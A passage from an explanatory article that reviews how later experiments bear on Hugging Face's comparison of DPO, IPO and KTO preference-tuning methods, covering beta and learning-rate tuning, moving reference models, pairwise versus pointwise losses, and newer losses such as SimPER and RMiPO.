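The single learning rate is a limitation that affects the methods less equally, because DPO already had a recipe that worked on Zephyr, and IPO and KTO did not. The scan varied beta for each method, but it did not test whether any method would do better with a larger or smaller learning rate.

KTO was at a bigger disadvantage, because Hugging Face didn't test the version that makes KTO distinctive. The script uses `kto_pair`, a loss that was an option in the DPO trainer. PyTorch's *DPOLoss*, a component based on TRL's code, shows that such a loss receives the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the trained model and the reference model. It has no input for the mismatched prompts and responses that Ethayarajh and colleagues use to estimate KTO's reference point, so any baseline must come from the same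 responses that the model is learning to favour or avoid.

Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* can use unpaired ratings, but in the comparison every good response came with a bad response to the same prompt. The results therefore don't show how KTO would perform on separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which DPO and IPO couldn't use directly. A low score for `kto_pair` only shows how a simplified KTO loss performs on paired data, which suit DPO and IPO.

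The preference pairs limit all three methods because training uses stored responses, not new ones generated by the model being trained. If the chosen and rejected answers tend to come from different sources, the model can widen the margin partly by learning to recognise one source's habits, such as length or formatting, without learning much about quality. Training can also end up suppressing text that the model would rarely have produced. Pairs sampled from the model itself might have led to a different ranking of the methods.

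Hugging Face published the script, the datasets and some of the trained models, and offered to release others on request. If it had published the weights of all 60 models, other researchers could have rescored them on a less noisy test without repeating the training. Rerunning the script now takes some care because TRL's DPO trainer no longer includes the `kto_pair` loss.

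## Have later experiments borne the findings out?

Later experiments mostly support the two main findings of Hugging Face's comparison, that the ranking of DPO, IPO and KTO depends on the starting model and that a beta as low as 0.01 can work well. They also suggest that most of the ten betas it tested were too high, and that DPO and IPO perform about equally well, each with a suitable beta.

### Rankings on other models and tests

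Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, came close to repeating the Zephyr half of the comparison. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback from three starting points: the raw base model, a Zephyr SFT checkpoint, and Mistral's own instruction-tuned chat model. Every run used TRL, a beta of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0000005. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, compared the methods on both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and report that they tuned each one thoroughly. The MT-Bench scores were:

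| Experiment | Starting model | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B, no SFT | 4.92 | 3.11 | 6.10 |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B after SFT | 6.75 | 6.18 | 6.65 |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 7.51 | 7.60 | 7.51 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Mistral 7B after SFT | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
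| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B after SFT | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.2 |

The order changes from row to row, which fits Argilla's view that the 2024 results were inconclusive. But IPO comes first on all three instruction-tuned models here, whereas in Hugging Face's runs it did well on Zephyr's SFT checkpoint and not on OpenHermes, a finished chat model. Many of the gaps are also tiny. Xiao and colleagues found that MT-Bench separates methods poorly, probably because it has few questions and grades each answer on its own.

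Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO is the best method in all three of their settings, but their MT-Bench scores don't support this. DPO is slightly ahead after SFT, and IPO is slightly ahead on the instruction-tuned model. KTO's one large lead is on the raw base model, which is useful to a developer who wants to skip SFT but is weak evidence about Hugging Face's runs. The IPO scores are also hard to interpret, because a beta of 0.1 in TRL meant something very different before and after the IPO correction, and the paper doesn't give the TRL version.

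The evidence for KTO is stronger on mathematics. In Saeidi and colleagues' runs after SFT, KTO scored 34.7% on GSM8K, compared with 30.6% for DPO and 31.3% for IPO. Xiao and colleagues found a wider gap on the equivalent Mistral model: 38.5% for KTO, 21.8% for DPO and 27.1% for IPO. On Llama 3 8B after SFT, however, KTO and DPO tied at about 39%.

DPO does best on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of AlpacaEval whose length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. DPO came first on all four models that Xiao and colleagues tested. On Llama 3 8B after SFT, it scored 18.2%, compared with 14.4% for IPO and 14.2% for KTO. The same three numbers appear in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), so the two papers are probably reporting the same runs and should count as one piece of evidence. In the 2025 paper,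 IPO beats DPO on Arena-Hard, another test with GPT-4 as judge, by 17.8% to 15.9%, and KTO scores 12.5%.

### Moving the reference model

The main experiment in *Learn Your Reference Model* lets the reference model change during training. In a "soft update", the reference's weights become a mixture after every step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

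Here θ is the weights of the model in training, and α is their share of the mixture. A "hard update" instead replaces the reference with a copy of the trained model after a fixed number of steps. With the better update for each method, the length-controlled score on Llama 3 8B rose from 18.2% to 27.7% for DPO, from 14.4% to 29.5% for IPO, and from 14.2% to 16.5% for KTO. IPO went from trailing DPO by 3.8 points to leading it by 1.8.

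A hard update makes the reference identical to the model being trained, so every margin returns to zero. DPO then pushes the margins up as strongly as it did at the start, and IPO again has to raise them all the way to its target. With either method, the model can move further from the SFT checkpoint than it could with a fixed reference. A smaller beta also allows this, so part of the gain may exist only because the original runs used too large a beta.

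### What is left after tuning

The same research group tuned beta directly in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025). They compared eight losses, including DPO and IPO but not KTO, and tried at least six betas for each, usually with several learning rates. The project took about 651 GPU-days. The best DPO and IPO results were close on every task in this table:

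| Model and task | DPO score | IPO score | Best DPO beta | Best IPO beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 11.4% | 11.2% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 26.8% | 28.2% | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 30.2% | 30.0% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, maths | 32.8% | 32.3% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The summary scores are win rates with GPT-4o as judge, the chat scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 results after training on UltraFeedback, and the maths scores are average accuracies on six problem sets.

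The SFT version of the 8B chat model scored 10.3%. DPO and IPO each added more than 16 points, and their scores differed by 1.4 points. Even that difference is doubtful, since the average across each method's three best settings was 26.2% for DPO and 27.1% for IPO, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0. On MT-Bench, with Kimi K2.5 as the judge model, DPO was slightly ahead, 5.31 to 5.22.

These 8B chat scores are also close to those DPO and IPO reached with a moving reference model. The comparison is rough because the starting models differ (Llama 3.1 versus Llama 3), but it suggests that tuning beta can achieve much of the same gain.

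Gorbatovski and colleagues found a larger gap between pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, and pointwise losses, which score each response separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods scored between 26.8% and 28.3%, and the four pointwise methods between 20.8% and 23.2%. On the 3B chat model the two groups overlapped.

DPO and IPO are both pairwise. KTO is pointwise, and one of the tested losses, APO-Zero, is a close relative:

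$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-Zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\,\ell_w) + \sigma(\beta\,\ell_l)$$

Here ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. KTO's loss, summed over the two responses in a pair, equals this formula plus a constant when its reference point z₀ is fixed at zero and both its weights are 1. APO-Zero scored 23.2% on the 8B chat model, 3.7 points below DPO, but its 92.6% win rate on Reddit summaries was the highest of the eight methods. This is only indirect evidence about KTO, because APO-Zero lacks KTO's moving reference point.

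Pairwise losses such as DPO and IPO depend only on the margin between the two log-ratios in a pair, so they don't change if training raises both by the same amount. A pointwise loss does change, so it also pushes the model to adjust the general level of its scores for each prompt. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pairwise losses do better because this adjustment uses up capacity the model needs for ranking harder pairs.

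They tested the idea by training very small neural networks on 2,000 synthetic examples, repeating each setup 1,000 times. When scores had no prompt-specific bias, all the losses ranked responses equally well. With such a bias, pointwise losses did worse in networks with about three hidden units but caught up in larger ones. These results fit the theory, but experiments on such small networks are weak evidence about a language model with 8 billion parameters.

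### How low beta should go

For models trained on UltraFeedback, the best betas were often below 0.01, the lowest value that Hugging Face tried. With Mistral 7B, the base of both models in the 2024 comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best results with a beta of 0.005 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO. Both values are below the range in Tunstall and Beeching's later advice, which was to try betas from 0.01 to 1.0. Higher values worked better in the maths runs, up to 0.1 for DPO, so a very low beta isn't a safe default for every task.

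The tuned values also help explain the effect of the IPO correction. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the summed form of IPO, as Hugging Face did before its fix. For two 200-token responses, a beta of 0.001 in the summed form gives the same target as a beta of 0.2 in the averaged form. The grid for the corrected runs therefore included a match for the later optimum, while every beta in the original runs was at least ten times too high. The correction may have helped IPO mainly because the grid then included good settings.

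With the best settings for Mistral 7B, DPO and IPO also have similar target margins. DPO implies a 90% preference at a margin of about 440, and IPO's target is 500. When both use the same beta, IPO with summed log-probabilities stays much closer to the reference model than DPO does. This could explain much of why IPO did poorly in experiments with this setup, including Saeidi and colleagues' if their version of TRL summed the log-probabilities.

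The learning rate also matters, and its ratio to beta is a rough measure of how far training lets the model move from the reference model. When Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted chat scores against this ratio, each method's curve was similar for the 3B and 8B models.

For DPO on Mistral 7B, the best ratio of learning rate to beta was 0.00006. Zephyr's learning rate gives almost the same ratio, 0.00005, at a beta of 0.01, but only a tenth of that at the usual beta of 0.1. If Hugging Face kept Zephyr's learning rate for its comparison, this would explain why a beta of 0.01 worked well.

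Later experiments give less support to the advice to use a learning rate about a hundred times lower than for SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues used 0.000006 for SFT on their chat models, and their best rates for DPO were between 6 and 20 times lower. Those DPO rates were similar to Zephyr's, so the absolute rate is probably a better starting point than the ratio to SFT.

In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also tested DPO on Mistral 7B at several betas. On MT-Bench, a beta of 0.01 did relatively well. Every other value did much worse, and some did worse than the SFT model. The training curves and validation results looked similar across the betas, so a developer who watched only those could easily have chosen a bad one.

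Some evidence suggests that IPO is especially sensitive to beta, though it comes from a different kind of model. In *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization* (2024), Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues trained CLIP, which matches images to captions, to ignore misleading words written on pictures. They tried betas from 0.01 to 1.5 and described IPO as "highly sensitive" to the choice. DPO and KTO got worse at very large betas on a dataset not used in training.

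The main experiments used a beta of 0.01 for IPO, 1 for DPO and 1.5 for KTO. Summing versus averaging over tokens can't explain this difference, because CLIP picks a whole caption from a fixed list and its probabilities don't shrink with the number of tokens. A more likely cause is IPO's target, which falls from 50 to 0.33 as beta rises from 0.01 to 1.5.

### Losses with less to tune

Xiao and colleagues avoid choosing a beta by leaving it out of the loss. Their method, SimPER, also does without a reference model. For each response it takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, p, and the loss is simply

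$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = p_l - p_w$$

where p_w belongs to the chosen response and p_l to the rejected one. If these are 0.6 and 0.5, the loss is −0.1. Reducing the rejected response's value to 0.1 improves the loss to −0.5, but after that only another 0.1 is available from the rejected side. The push against a rejected response therefore fades as the response becomes unlikely, without any beta to control it.

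On Llama 3 8B after SFT, SimPER scored 25.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.2% for DPO, though both scored 7.7 on MT-Bench. Some of this lead may come from suboptimal DPO settings, since Gorbatovski and colleagues got much higher DPO scores on Llama 3.1. Developers still have to choose a learning rate for SimPER.

Liao and colleagues instead adjust the loss for each preference pair. Their method, RMiPO, builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over tokens and requires the chosen response to win by a set amount, γ (gamma). RMiPO adapts γ and leaves beta fixed. For each pair, it works as follows:

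1. The model calculates the log-probability of each response given the prompt, and again without the prompt. Subtracting the second from the first gives the response's pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the prompt raises the probability of that response. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" gets little credit because it is likely after almost any prompt.
2. Subtracting the rejected response's PMI from the chosen one's gives a difference, d. A large positive d means that the model already sees the chosen response as more specific to the prompt.
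3. The required margin is then

$$\gamma = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\min})\,e^{-\max(0,\,d)}$$

4. The loss is −log σ(s − γ), where s is beta times the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token.

If the limits on γ are 0 and 1, a pair with a d of 2 has a required margin of 0.14, so training soon pushes less on that pair. If d is zero or negative, the required margin is 1, and training keeps pushing for longer. Liao and colleagues report better results than existing methods and a reduction of more than 15% in training overhead. But RMiPO users still have to choose beta and the two limits on γ.

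Their theoretical reason for adapting γ is also weak. They argue that beta only rescales the gradients and does not change the solution training converges to. For DPO, this conflicts with the formula for the best margin, which doubles when beta halves. It is also hard to reconcile with their finding that DPO's MT-Bench scores vary sharply with beta.

### The starting model and the data

The starting model usually matters more than the choice of loss. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, DPO reached 18.2% on AlpacaEval 2 from the Llama 3 8B SFT checkpoint and 40.3% from Meta's instruction-tuned version. The two models scored 6.2% and 26.0% before preference tuning, so most of that gap was already there.

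DPO also added slightly more to the instruction-tuned model than to the SFT checkpoint, 14.3 points compared with 12.0. The preference pairs may have contributed to the difference. Xiao and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model on its own responses, scored by a separate ranking model, but trained the SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback's stored responses. Because both the model and the data changed, the experiment can't separate their effects.

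More data of the same kind seems to add little. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that doing SFT on about 10% of the UltraChat dataset, or 21,000 conversations, before preference tuning was enough to reach at least 95% of the full-data score. Saeidi and colleagues got their best MT-Bench scores with 1,000 to 10,000 preference pairs out of about 63,000. But their larger datasets also meant more training steps, and because they kept beta and the learning rate fixed, the model had more chance to drift too far from the reference model. A different beta might have made better use of the extra pairs.

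### Tasks with checkable answers

Math problems can test these methods without relying on another model to judge the answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on about 53,000 preference pairs of worked solutions. On the 7B model, DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K's school-level problems from 66.8% after SFT to 83.0%. It helped much less on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, the base model scored 2.9%, the SFT model 0.8% and the DPO model 1.1%.

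When a program can check answers, developers can instead use reinforcement learning to reward the model's own correct solutions, without preference pairs. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not compare DPO or IPO with this approach, and they limit their conclusions to training on stored pairs. The case for preference pairs is stronger in open-ended chat, where no program can check an answer but a judge can often tell which of two is better.
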